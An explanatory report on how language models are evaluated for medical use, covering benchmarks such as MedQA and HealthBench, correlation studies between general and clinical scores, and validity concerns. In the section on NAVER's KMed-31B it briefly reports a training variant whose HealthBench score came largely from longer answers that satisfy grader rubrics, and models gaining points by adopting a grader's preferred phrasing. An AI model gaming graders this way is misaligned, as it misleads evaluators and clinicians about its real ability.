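# General and Domain-Specific Benchmarks for Judging Language Models in Medicine

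## What a benchmark measures and what clinical use requires

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. Developers train it on a very large body of text, and it can then answer questions, summarise documents, write code and hold a conversation. GPT, Gemini and Claude are general-purpose models, so the same program can help with tax forms and with chest pain. Other models and products are specialised for medicine. *A roadmap for medical large language models* (Sha, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers usually make these by training a general-purpose model further on medical text, and increasingly also connect it to medical sources that it can search. Both kinds produce likely text, which can be wrong, so a hospital has to test a model before using it.

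The usual test of a language model is a benchmark, which *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) defines as a fixed set of tasks and a procedure for scoring the answers. Because both stay the same, two hospitals can run the same test on different models and compare the results. General benchmarks cover broad abilities such as knowledge, mathematics or coding, while domain-specific benchmarks cover one field, here medicine as a whole or a single specialty such as radiology.

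### Items, answers and scores

The single questions or tasks in a benchmark are its items. Here are three invented ones.

- From a general test: a ferry has room for 40 cars and makes six crossings a day. On Tuesday a quarter of the places stayed empty. How many cars did it carry? (Answer: 180.)
- From a medical examination: a 62-year-old man who takes lisinopril for high blood pressure has had a dry cough for two months. His chest X-ray is normal. What is the most likely cause? (A) tuberculosis, (B) the lisinopril, (C) heart failure, (D) lung cancer. (Answer: B.)
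- From a radiology test: a chest X-ray, with the question "What is abnormal, and on which side?" (Answer: a collapsed lung, on the left.)

The reference standard is the answer that counts as correct, along with the method that established it. The answer comes from arithmetic for the ferry question and from an examination board for the cough question. Somebody has to judge the X-ray, and it matters whether the reference standard came from one radiologist, a panel of three, or a later CT scan that showed the lung in more detail. McKinney and colleagues note that reference standards in medical studies vary widely in rigour, from codes already in patients' charts to the consensus of an expert panel.

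A model's score can change a lot depending on the scoring rule. Most of the older tests use accuracy, the percentage of items right, which readers should compare with what guessing would earn (25% with four options). Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 tasks that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a photograph. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When models earned credit only for consistent success over repeated tries and closely related versions of a task, the same five averaged 85.8%. A radiology department would probably care more about the lower number because it reads scans all day.

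### The tests that come up most often

Four general tests recur in announcements of new models:

- MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, has 15,908 four-option questions on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law.
- GSM8K, from Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, has 8,500 school word problems of two to eight steps, about 1,000 of them for testing; the final number decides the mark.
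- HumanEval, from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), has 164 hand-written programming problems, and a computer runs each solution against an average of 7.7 checks.
- *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) has 2,500 expert-written questions in more than a hundred subjects; its organisers kept only questions that stumped the leading models of the day.

Three medical tests come up just as regularly:

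- MedQA, which Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) presented in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, has 12,723 English questions from medical licensing examinations, plus two larger sets in Chinese.
- *MedMCQA* (2022) has 194,000 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance examinations, across 21 subjects.
- PubMedQA has 1,000 questions about findings in the biomedical research literature.

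Scores on these tests have climbed quickly. In 2020, the best method Jin and colleagues tried got 36.7% of the English MedQA questions right. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), Ren, Fan and colleagues measured 78% for Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, on a version with five options instead of four.

General and medical benchmarks overlap. MMLU has a subject called Professional Medicine, made of practice questions for the US medical licensing examination, and Ren and colleagues count six of its 57 subjects as clinically or biologically relevant. *ReThinker* (2026) reports that biology and medicine make up about 10% of the text-only questions in Humanity's Last Exam. So a general score usually includes some medicine, but only as a small part. That part can also be close to zero. Artificial Analysis ranks models, and its methodology page, *Intelligence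 Benchmarking*, lists HealthBench, a test built on health conversations, among the extra evaluations that do not count towards its headline index.

### Which benchmark, which model

A reader therefore needs to know what kind of test a score came from and what kind of model was tested. The table has an example of each combination. The GPT-6 Astra figure comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and the other numbers come from Ren and colleagues, who tested small models that anyone can download. MedGemma 4B is a medical version of the general-purpose Gemma 3 4B, so the two can be compared fairly.

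| | General-purpose model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| General benchmark | GPT-6 Astra: 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems | MedGemma 4B: 55% on the medical questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder MMLU (Gemma 3 4B: 50%) |
| Domain benchmark | Qwen3-8B: 78% on MedQA | MedGemma 4B: 60% on MedQA (Gemma 3 4B: 46%) |

The top right cell is a compromise, since Ren and colleagues used only the medical part of a general test.

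The results from Ren and colleagues give some support to the claim that general models outperform medically tuned ones. Qwen3-8B, with no medical tuning, averaged 66.0% over eight tests, while the best of thirteen medically tuned models averaged 61.3%. The comparison slightly favors Qwen3-8B because the tuned models were built from weaker general models. Twelve of the thirteen did beat the model they started from. People often conflate this claim with the claim that general benchmarks suffice, which the study did not test. All eight tests consisted of medical questions, so the results don't show whether scores in mathematics or coding could have replaced the medical scores. Finding out would require giving many models both kinds of test and checking whether the rankings agree.

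General benchmarks could also remain useful even if specialised models performed better. If medical tuning added ten points to any model's performance on the ward, every specialised model would beat the model it came from, but a general benchmark would still be a good guide to which model to tune.

### The theory test and the road test

In many countries, learner drivers take a theory test, with questions about road signs and stopping distances, and a practical test, in which they drive through traffic with an examiner. These tests illustrate two terms from the study of testing.

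Construct validity is whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A driving theory test has construct validity if a high mark reflects knowledge of the rules of the road, but not if candidates pass by memorising a leaked answer sheet or fail because the print is too small. Predictive validity is how well a test score forecasts a later or separate outcome that matters, such as passing the road test or avoiding a crash in the first year of driving.

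A test can measure what it is meant to measure without forecasting outcomes, and the reverse is also possible. A driving theory test might measure knowledge of the rules perfectly and still forecast crashes badly, because a driver who speeds may know the limit as well as anyone. An insurer can forecast crashes fairly well from a driver's age, which doesn't measure driving skill. Medical benchmarks therefore need a separate argument for each property. MedQA questions come from real licensing examinations, which is a decent reason to think that they measure examination knowledge, but not yet a reason to think that the score forecasts what a model does with a patient's record.

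Developers of general benchmarks sometimes distinguish between test scores and practical ability themselves. *Humanity's Last Exam* states that a high score would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended academic questions, but would not by itself suggest that a model can do research on its own. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra...* (Hong, 2026) later tested six models on real tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two models at the top of its general capability index. The test involved a single employer with no patients, so it proves little about hospitals, but tests on real tasks are the right kind of evidence.

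A benchmark also cannot help predict which model will do better in the clinic if every model scores near the maximum. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the leading models score close to its ceiling and the gaps between them are no larger than chance would produce. Nearly half of the 60 language benchmarks they examined were saturated. They add that saturation need not be a bad sign, because if the benchmark is valid, the task it tests counts as solved. Models that have solved that task still need to be tested on clinical work itself.

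### What a radiologist does

The invented question about the man with the cough states that his chest X-ray is normal. In a hospital, someone has to establish that, usually a radiologist.

The work starts when the man's family doctor requests a chest X-ray and gives a reason, perhaps "dry cough, two months, takes lisinopril". The radiologist uses the reason to work out what the doctor wants to know and whether an X-ray is the right examination for it. A technologist takes the images. The radiologist checks that they are good enough to read, looks through them systematically, including areas unrelated to the cough, and compares them with any earlier ones.

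Then the radiologist writes a report, which has two main parts. The findings describe what the images show, such as a heart of normal size, no fluid around the lungs, and a 12-millimetre spot in the upper right lung that was absent three years ago. In the impression, the radiologist interprets the spot as a new nodule, which could be an old infection or an early cancer, and recommends a CT scan. A good impression answers the doctor's question and puts the most important point first.

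After the radiologist writes the report, people still have to act on it. If the X-ray had shown a collapsed lung, the radiologist would have phoned, since a report can sit unread for hours. The nodule is less urgent, but the message still has to reach the family doctor, somebody has to book the CT scan, and somebody has to notice if the man misses it.

The invented radiology item ("What is abnormal, and on which side?") tests only whether a model can identify and locate an abnormality when the question already states that one is present. It does not cover the request, the comparison with old images, the choice of what to put first, the telephone call or the missed appointment. A department could buy a model with a perfect score on such items and still have problems at any of those points.

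### Four claims and the evidence for each

People use benchmark scores to back claims of very different strength. For the man with the cough they run, from the weakest to the strongest:

1. The model knows the fact. Lisinopril can cause a dry cough.
2. The model answers a realistic case. From his full record and his X-ray, it picks out both the drug and the nodule.
3. The model helps a clinician. Doctors who use it miss fewer nodules, or finish sooner, than doctors who work without it.
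4. The model helps a patient. He gets the right treatment earlier, or avoids a scan that he did not need.

Claims about a medical language model range from knowing facts to being ready for clinical use, and evidence for one claim does not establish the next. Examination-style tests are adequate evidence that a model knows medical facts. McKinney and colleagues say that these tests can give an early signal, but that the field increasingly regards them as insufficient for judging whether a model is ready for clinical use.

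Testing how a model handles realistic cases requires questions that resemble them, and newer benchmarks such as HealthBench, MedHELM and MR-Bench move in that direction. Ren and colleagues built MR-Bench from 1,000 hospital admissions. In one task the model is given a patient's diagnoses, history and part of the prescription list, and has to pick the missing medication from eight options. In the other it picks the procedures that the patient underwent. MedGemma 4B, a medically tuned version of Gemma 3 4B, beat the original by 17% on the average of eight examination-style and literature tests, but did 27% worse on MR-Bench, with an average accuracy of 26.9% against 37.1%. Medical tuning had raised the examination scores but made the model worse at the hospital tasks, so anyone choosing between the two by examination scores would have picked the worse one for this job. This is only one small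 model, though, and all nine medical models derived from Llama models gained on both kinds of test. The MR-Bench answer key also records what hospital staff did, so a model that picks a different but reasonable drug is marked wrong.

Question sets, however realistic, cannot show whether a model helps clinicians, because no clinician takes part in the test. An accurate model may add nothing if the doctor already had the answer, and a wrong but fluent one can talk a doctor out of a correct diagnosis. Measuring the benefit requires comparing clinicians with and without the model, ideally in a randomized trial. McKinney and colleagues describe an intermediate stage, silent deployment, in which the model runs on live cases without influencing care. This tests the model under real conditions, including gaps in the records, but does not show whether it helps clinicians. Software can also help clinicians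 without passing lower-level tests, such as those of medical knowledge. A program that tidies the wording of reports might save a radiologist an hour a day even if it couldn't answer a question about lisinopril.

Benefit to the patient is the claim furthest removed from a benchmark score. Suppose the model flags the nodule, the radiologist agrees and the report goes out, but nobody books the CT scan. Every earlier claim still holds, but the patient is no better off. Randomised comparison with routine care provides the strongest available evidence of benefit, but researchers face a difficult choice of which outcomes to measure. McKinney and colleagues point out that outcomes such as death matter most but have many causes besides the model, while outcomes that are easy to trace to the model tend to matter less to patients.

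## Whether general benchmark scores predict clinical performance

When developers release a model, they publish its scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge. If those scores predict how well the model handles medical work, a hospital could rely on them and skip much of its own testing. *Questioning Our Questions* (Kim and Yoon, 2025) compares models' benchmark scores with 702 medical results for 85 models, drawn from 168 published studies.

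### Comparing two rankings

Kim and Yoon relied mainly on Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how two tests rank the models and ignores the size of the gaps between their scores. This suits medical studies because one study may count correct answers while another asks doctors to rate free-text replies.

| Model | General score | Clinical score | General rank | Clinical rank | Rank difference | Squared |
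|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 64 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 91 | 75 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 84 | 70 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 70 | 48 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 55 | 52 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 8. With n models, the formula is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1)), which here gives 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. Identical rankings give 1, completely reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings average about 0.

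In this example the general test separates strong models from weak ones fairly well, since A, B and C take the top three places on both tests. But it would mislead a hospital that had already narrowed its choice to those three, because it ranks A first and A is the worst of the three on clinical tasks. Among these three, the rank correlation between the tests is −0.5. Three models are too few to prove anything, but the same problem occurs with real models.

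Kim and Yoon also report Kendall's tau, which is based on how pairs of models are ordered. The five models form ten pairs, and the general test puts seven in the right order and three in the wrong order, so tau is (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (tau + 1)/2, which is 70% here.

### What Kim and Yoon did

They searched for papers published between January 2023 and early January 2025 and got 19,322 hits. After filtering by title, they used a small language model to help screen abstracts and full texts. They kept studies that tested at least three language models on a medical task with at least 20 test cases, which left 195 tasks. For each model on each task, they took one score, preferably from the simplest way of asking the question, and converted it to a scale from 0 to 100.

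Next they collected the models' published benchmark scores. Nine benchmarks were medical: MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and six medical or biological subjects from MMLU. Six were general: MMLU as a whole, MMLU-Pro, GSM8K, HumanEval, MATH (competition mathematics) and BBH (a set of hard reasoning puzzles). Developers do not report every score for every model, and 42.4% of the medical scores and 40.6% of the general ones were missing.

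Kim and Yoon estimated the missing scores from the ones they had. They first filled every gap with the median score. Then, one benchmark at a time, they predicted each missing score from the same model's scores on the other benchmarks of that kind, medical or general, and repeated this for up to 50 rounds. They ran the whole procedure several times and kept the median estimate. When they tested it by hiding a tenth of the known scores, the estimates were off by an average of 2.0 points on the medical benchmarks and 4.2 on the general ones.

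Finally, for each task, they correlated the models' benchmark scores with their results, giving somewhat more weight to tasks with more test cases. The table shows eleven of the fifteen benchmarks. The last column uses only published scores, not the estimates.

| Benchmark | Kind | Rank correlation with medical results | Published scores only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | medical | 0.588 | 0.603 |
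| MMLU Medical Genetics | medical | 0.562 | 0.607 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | general | 0.540 | 0.567 |
| MedMCQA | medical | 0.539 | 0.597 |
| HumanEval (coding) | general | 0.524 | 0.522 |
| MMLU | general | 0.518 | 0.515 |
| BBH | general | 0.446 | 0.551 |
| MATH | general | 0.423 | 0.258 |
| MMLU-Pro | general | 0.404 | 0.166 |
| PubMedQA | medical | 0.390 | 0.382 |
| MMLU Anatomy | medical | 0.297 | 0.543 |

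Kim and Yoon conclude that MedQA predicts clinical performance best, but it leads the general benchmarks only slightly in their figures. GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, reaches 0.540, as high as MedMCQA, which consists entirely of medical entrance questions. HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, reaches 0.524. Kendall's tau is 0.520 for MedQA and 0.465 for HumanEval, so someone choosing between two models would pick the one that performs better clinically about 76 times in 100 with MedQA and about 73 times in 100 with HumanEval.

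### Why a mathematics test does nearly as well

General and medical benchmarks rank models in much the same order. Kim and Yoon found a rank correlation of 0.91 between MedQA and GSM8K among the 51 models with published scores on both. MedQA's correlation was also 0.91 with MMLU and 0.88 with HumanEval.

Because GSM8K and MedQA agree so closely, using both seems hardly better than using one. According to the standard formula for combining two predictors, adding MedQA to GSM8K would raise the correlation with medical results from 0.54 to 0.59, and adding GSM8K to MedQA would raise it by practically nothing. These are rough estimates, because they treat rank correlations as ordinary ones and combine numbers from different sets of models.

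Nagarajan, Klotzman and colleagues, in *Taxonomy Portraits* (2025), found similar agreement with a different method. They took 33 small, downloadable models with scores on nine medical and six general tests, and used a program that groups models with similar scores to split them into a stronger and a weaker group, once by the medical scores and once by the general ones. Thirty-one models landed in the same group both times. The other two, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 and Vicuna-7B, were in the stronger group on medicine and the weaker group on general tests. This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because almost any test would tell models of such different sizes apart. They range from GPT-2 to a model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the weaker group consisted mostly of the smallest ones.

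The age of the models probably explains much of the agreement between benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed Artificial Analysis leaderboard scores on twelve non-medical benchmarks. Among the 96 model versions scored on all twelve, every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. A single factor accounted for about three quarters of the variation that the benchmarks shared, and release date accounted for about half of the variation in that factor. Later models have newer data and better training methods, so they tend to be better at everything.

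Kim and Yoon did not adjust for release date, so part of the 0.54 for GSM8K may reflect that newer models are better at both school mathematics and medical questions. If a developer trained a model to be unusually good at arithmetic and changed nothing else, its GSM8K score would rise, but there would be no reason to expect it to read a patient's record any better.

### Some medical tasks are much harder to forecast

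Kim and Yoon broke down the MedQA correlation by task type and by question source. The breakdowns cover at most 94 of the 195 tasks.

| Type of task | Correlation with MedQA | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending treatment | 0.80 | 5 |
| Clinical knowledge | 0.70 | 25 |
| Diagnosis | 0.70 | 26 |
| Answering patients' questions | 0.52 | 7 |
| Overall management of a patient | 0.48 | 14 |
| Extracting information from text | 0.28 | 13 |

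| Source of the questions | Correlation with MedQA | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Board examinations | 0.76 | 19 |
| Quizzes | 0.66 | 20 |
| Frequently asked questions | 0.58 | 8 |
| Clinical vignettes (short case descriptions) | 0.54 | 34 |
| Other | 0.36 | 13 |

MedQA scores best predict performance on tasks that resemble MedQA. They predict board examination results well, as expected from a set of examination questions, but predict information extraction poorly. A radiology department, for example, may want a model to read thousands of reports like the one on the man with the cough and the lung nodule, and list the size and position of every nodule so that someone can check who still needs a CT scan. MedQA tests knowledge such as which drug causes a cough, which helps little with that task.

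The exact figures in these tables are unreliable because the average task in the collection had results for only 3.6 models. With three models and no ties, Spearman's correlation can take only four values: 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1. The 0.80 for treatment comes from five tasks, so it is probably based on about twenty model results. The overall pattern seems more trustworthy than any single row, because the correlation falls in both tables as the tasks become less like examination questions.

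The breakdown by medical field is even harder to interpret. Values range from 0.87 for orthopaedics and procedures (9 tasks) to 0.38 for general internal medicine (22 tasks), and it is odd that a broad medical examination does worst in general medicine. The category closest to radiology, which combines dermatology with imaging, is at 0.62 over ten tasks.

### How clinical the results are

Kim and Yoon overstate their 702 results by describing them as real-world clinical performance. Multiple-choice questions produced 66% of the results, and expert ratings produced the rest. Board examinations account for 16% of the results, quizzes for 23%, and clinical vignettes for 39%. The vignettes include cases based on real patient data, published case reports, and patients that a language model invented. The 0.59 therefore partly reflects how well scores on one examination predict scores on another.

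Excluding examinations lowers the correlation with MedQA less than one might expect. It is 0.60 for multiple-choice tasks, 0.55 for tasks where experts rated the answers, and 0.54 for vignettes. But vignettes are still tidy written cases, and all of these figures describe models working alone. A doctor or patient who uses a model may get less out of it.

Errors in the data probably bias the result in the other direction. Many medical papers say only "GPT-4" or "ChatGPT" without giving the version, so Kim and Yoon assumed the newest version available three months before a journal received the paper, or six months before a conference published it. Some of those guesses must be wrong, and mislabelled models make any real relation look weaker. The 0.59 may therefore be too low for the tasks Kim and Yoon collected, though too high for patient care.

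The estimated scores strongly affect the results for some benchmarks. With published scores only, MMLU-Pro drops from 0.404 to 0.166 and MMLU Anatomy rises from 0.297 to 0.543, so this study is not a sound basis for conclusions about either test. The main result is more robust, because MedQA, GSM8K and HumanEval barely change and MedQA's lead over GSM8K shrinks only slightly, from 0.048 to 0.036.

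The biggest limitation for a reader today is the age of the models. The search ended in January 2025, and Kim and Yoon acknowledge that they missed the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. More than half of the results came from the GPT family, in versions from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. Nearly any test can easily rank GPT-4 above GPT-3.5, but hospitals now face a harder choice between several strong models released within months of each other.

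### Telling the best models apart

A test can sort a wide range of models well and a narrow range badly, an effect known as range restriction. Height forecasts basketball skill fairly well across a whole town, but much less well within a professional team, where nearly everyone is tall. There is a standard formula for the size of the effect. Call the correlation across all models r. Call u the spread (standard deviation) of the shortlisted models' scores divided by the spread of all models' scores. If all models scatter by 15 points around their average and the shortlisted ones by 5, u is 1/3. The correlation within the shortlist is then

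r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

The formula comes from splitting the variation in clinical performance into a part tied to the benchmark and a part unrelated to it. With r = 0.59, the benchmark accounts for r², or about 35%, of the variation among all models, and the other 65% is unrelated. On a shortlist with a third of the spread in benchmark scores, the part tied to the benchmark shrinks by a factor of nine, from 35 to about 4, while the unrelated part stays at 65. The benchmark now accounts for 4 parts in 69, or about 6%, and the square root of that gives a correlation of 0.24.

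| Spread of the shortlist compared with all models | If r = 0.59 (MedQA) | If r = 0.54 (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| One half | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| One third | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| One fifth | 0.14 | 0.13 |

So a score that separates weak models from strong ones barely sorts the top ones, and it makes little difference whether the score comes from a medical or a general test. The score is still useful for throwing out weak candidates. The calculation rests on several assumptions:

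- The relation is a straight line, so that an extra point on the benchmark goes with the same clinical improvement at the top of the scale as at the bottom.
- Models scatter around that line equally widely at every level.
- The hospital chose its shortlist by the benchmark score, and not by something else that is linked to clinical performance.
- The starting figure is an ordinary (Pearson) correlation across all models.

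Kim and Yoon's 0.59 does not meet the last condition, since it is an average of rank correlations within small groups. Their ordinary correlation for MedQA is 0.63, which would give 0.26 instead of 0.24. The small groups are a bigger problem, because each study's researchers had already chosen which models to compare, and nobody knows how the spread within those groups relates to the spread within a hospital's shortlist. The assumption of a straight-line relationship is also doubtful near the top of the scale. If benchmark scores have reached their ceiling, models can keep improving clinically without scoring higher, and the true correlation would be even lower than the formula suggests. The 0.24 is best treated as an illustration of how quickly a decent correlation can shrink.

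Leading models now score almost the same on MedQA but differ widely on HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult health conversations graded against physicians' criteria. In 2026 a team at NAVER, a South Korean internet company, ran several leading models on both tests. With extended reasoning switched on, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.3%, 96.4% and 96.5% on MedQA, and 42.3, 36.1 and 23.1 on HealthBench Hard. The order is reversed, though the MedQA gaps are so small that another run could change the order on that test. The MedQA scores would not have helped a hospital choose among these models for difficult conversations.

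### Medical training can leave general scores almost unchanged

NAVER ran these tests to evaluate its medical model, KMed-31B, which it described in November 2026. The company built the model by further training Gemma-4-31B-IT, a general-purpose Google model that anyone can download, on examination questions, case reports and simulated consultations. Because NAVER tested the model before and after this training, the figures show how the training changed each kind of score. These are the results without extended reasoning.

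| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 23.0 | 41.9 |
| HealthBench Professional (requests from clinicians) | 37.9 | 50.2 |
| MedQA | 93.1 | 94.4 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 97.4 | 98.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 80.3 | 83.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 85.1 | 85.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 90.9 | 88.2 |
| BFCL-v3 (calling software functions) | 75.0 | 72.3 |
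| τ-bench (using tools during a conversation) | 70.5 | 69.5 |

The six general scores fell by 0.3 points on average, while HealthBench Hard rose by 19 points. Anyone comparing the two models by general scores would have judged them equal, and MedQA would have shown little difference, since it rose by only 1.3 points. In this case, the models differed much more on open conversations, in which a good reply has to ask for missing details or admit uncertainty, than on questions with one correct answer, whether medical or general.

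It is less clear how much better KMed-31B would be with real patients. NAVER trained it partly with rubrics, the same kind of grading that HealthBench uses, so some of the gain may come from learning what graders reward. Longer answers also tend to satisfy more points on a rubric. In one NAVER experiment, a training variant scored 56.2 on HealthBench Hard but only 3.8 after a correction for length. The team avoided that variant, but its headline scores are not corrected for length, and correcting them changes the order of the models on HealthBench Hard.

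Medical training can also lower general scores. *MeditronFO* (2026) describes a recipe for turning general-purpose models into medical ones and uses three general tests to check that they have not forgotten too much. The version built on Gemma-3-27B lost 6.5 points on average, while MedGemma-27B, Google's own medical version of the same model, lost 1.9. A few other versions gained on MMLU-Pro, but not necessarily because their general knowledge improved. The grading program accepted only answers phrased as "the answer is (X)", and most of the gain came from the newly trained models using that phrase more often.

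These results are consistent with Kim and Yoon, who compared different models, many of them from different years. Newer or larger models tend to be better at both mathematics and medicine, but medical training can raise a single model's medical scores without raising its general scores. General scores are therefore a poor way for a hospital to compare a medical model with the general-purpose model it came from, and a drop of a few points in them is not a good reason to reject the medical version.

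### More recent attempts to link the scores

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *HEARTS*, tested 16 models on 110 tasks involving measurements from the body over time, such as sleep recordings, blood glucose and the sound of a cough. They found no meaningful linear correlation between the results and an index of general ability, but they had first removed the models that did worse than a simple baseline. Their results put Nemotron Nano (0.47) and Llama 4 Maverick (0.58) below the baseline of 0.61, and the other fourteen models between 0.61 and 0.69. Removing the weakest models narrowed the range of scores, so a weak correlation was likely whatever the relation across all models. The result is still relevant to a hospital choosing among good models, because their scores fall in a similarly narrow range.

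*FDARxBench* (2026), a test about the assessment of generic drugs, reports that its scores have a correlation of −0.41 with MedQA scores across ten models, and of 0.12 with scores on Humanity's Last Exam. Its questions require a model to combine several passages from a supplied text, and the paper interprets the negative correlation as a sign that MedQA instead rewards memorised knowledge. That may be true, but ten models are too few to show it. The paper notes that, with this sample size, only correlations stronger than about 0.63 in either direction would be statistically significant. The usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of −0.83 to 0.30 for the correlation with MedQA.

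Evidence in the other direction is just as thin. In *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), evaluators' ratings of how capable six models seemed at clinical reasoning broadly followed the models' accuracy on a diagnostic benchmark. The paper reports an R² of 0.97 for a smoothed curve, but a flexible curve will fit almost any six points. The benchmark was also medical, so the study doesn't show whether the ratings would have followed a mathematics score. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) did include general tests, and PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors* reports a correlation of 0.61 between safe medical advice and GPQA Diamond scores, close to Kim and Yoon's figures.

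A good score in medicine as a whole may not carry over to a particular specialty. *LiveMedBench* (2026) compares models' scores across 38 specialties. Scores in cardiology, infectious disease, haematology and lung medicine correlate with one another above 0.9, so a model that does well in one of them almost always does well in the others. Scores in pathology and radiation oncology correlate less closely with the rest. The paper attributes this to the distinct knowledge those fields need, but having few questions in a specialty would also lower its correlations by making the scores noisier. Treating cancer with radiation is a different job from reading scans, so the radiation oncology result is at best an indirect warning for radiology.

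*The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (2026) comes closer to a radiologist's work. It compares models on 86 medical tasks by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case with a condition than to one without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The best score on each task averaged 0.94 for medical knowledge, 0.93 for understanding medical text, 0.84 for findings on flat images, and 0.69 for findings on three-dimensional scans, with a margin of error from 0.60 to 0.79 for the scans.

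The best model reached 0.99 on MedQA and 1.00 at picking out findings already stated in a chest X-ray report, but even the best models averaged 0.69 on tasks like reading a CT scan. Near-perfect scores on text can therefore go with mediocre results on images. These are averages, not correlations, so they don't show whether the models with the best text scores are also the best at reading scans.

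## Medical benchmarks: from examination questions to clinical tasks

MedQA can still separate a mixed group of models. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) tested 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks, and the average MedQA score was 78%. Among the best models, however, the differences have almost disappeared. The top three models in NAVER's runs were about 0.1 percentage points apart. On a 1,000-question test, the choice of questions alone can move a score of 96% by about 1.2 points in either direction. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MedHELM MedQA* page lists a 1,000-question version as saturated.

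Harder questions leave models more room to improve, but a test can also be too hard to tell models apart. On MedXpertQA, the hardest automatically marked test in Medmarks, large models averaged about 29% and tiny ones about 15%. On an easy set of questions about medical codes, they averaged 95% and 41%. The easy test therefore separated the two groups far better, although large models had little room left to improve on it.

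The examination format also makes the task easier for the model. In the question about the man with the cough, lisinopril is one of four options, so a model could choose it by ruling out tuberculosis, heart failure and lung cancer, without considering side effects. His family doctor would not have a list of options. Ren and colleagues add that examination questions often lack context that a clinician would need.

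The order of the answer options can change a model's score. Warner and colleagues ran the same questions several times, both with the options shuffled and with their order fixed. On M-ARC, a small test, Grok 4's best and worst scores were 11 points apart with shuffling and 2 points apart without. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap was 5 points with shuffling and 2 or 3 without.

### What a review of 39 benchmarks found

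Researchers have responded by building tests that look more like clinical work. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025) identifies 39 medical benchmarks from a search of four databases up to the end of August 2025. It classes 21 as knowledge-based (mostly examination questions), 15 as practice-based (imitating clinical work) and 3 as a mixture.

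| Kind of test | Scores that Gong and colleagues report |
|---|---|
| Knowledge-based benchmarks | 84–90% |
| Practice-based benchmarks | 45–69% |
| Safety assessments | 40–50% |

The review concludes that high examination scores do not translate into clinical competence. The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the percentages measure different things. The practice-based figures include 60% for HealthBench, which is a share of the points on a marking scheme, and 46% for DiagnosisArena, a test of diagnosis. A lower score on a different kind of test does not necessarily show less competence. For this reason, the review did not pool the results. It also could not fully assess the methods of 10 of the 39 benchmarks because the papers left out too much information.

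A better comparison would keep the task the same and change only how the model gets the information. Gong and colleagues cite work of this kind, in which models made the right diagnosis in 82% of written case descriptions but in only 62.7% of conversations with a patient over several turns. In a conversation, the model has to find out the facts that a written case supplies.

The review's scores are out of date. Its 60% for HealthBench matches the score of o3, a model from early 2025, and several generations have followed. The review is more useful as a guide to the kinds of test than as a measure of what current models can do.

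### HealthBench: replies marked against a doctor's list

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, the company worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to create 5,000 realistic conversations in 49 languages and across 26 specialties. Each conversation ends with a user message, and the model has to write the next reply.

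HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) describes how HealthBench scores replies. Doctors write a rubric for each conversation, listing criteria such as facts the reply should include or jargon it should avoid. There are about 48,000 criteria, or nearly ten per conversation. GPT-4.1 then decides whether the reply meets each criterion. The score is the points for the criteria met divided by the maximum possible.

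Suppose the man with the cough writes, "I've had a dry cough for two months. My X-ray was normal. Could it be my lisinopril, and should I stop taking it?" The criteria and points in this example are invented.

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names lisinopril as a likely cause | +7 | 7 | 7 |
| Advises him to ask his doctor about a different drug | +8 | 0 | 8 |
| Lists warning signs, such as coughing up blood | +5 | 5 | 0 |
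| Uses plain language | +2 | 2 | 2 |
| Tells him to stop the tablets without asking anyone | −8 | −8 | 0 |
| **Total** | **22 possible** | **6** | **17** |

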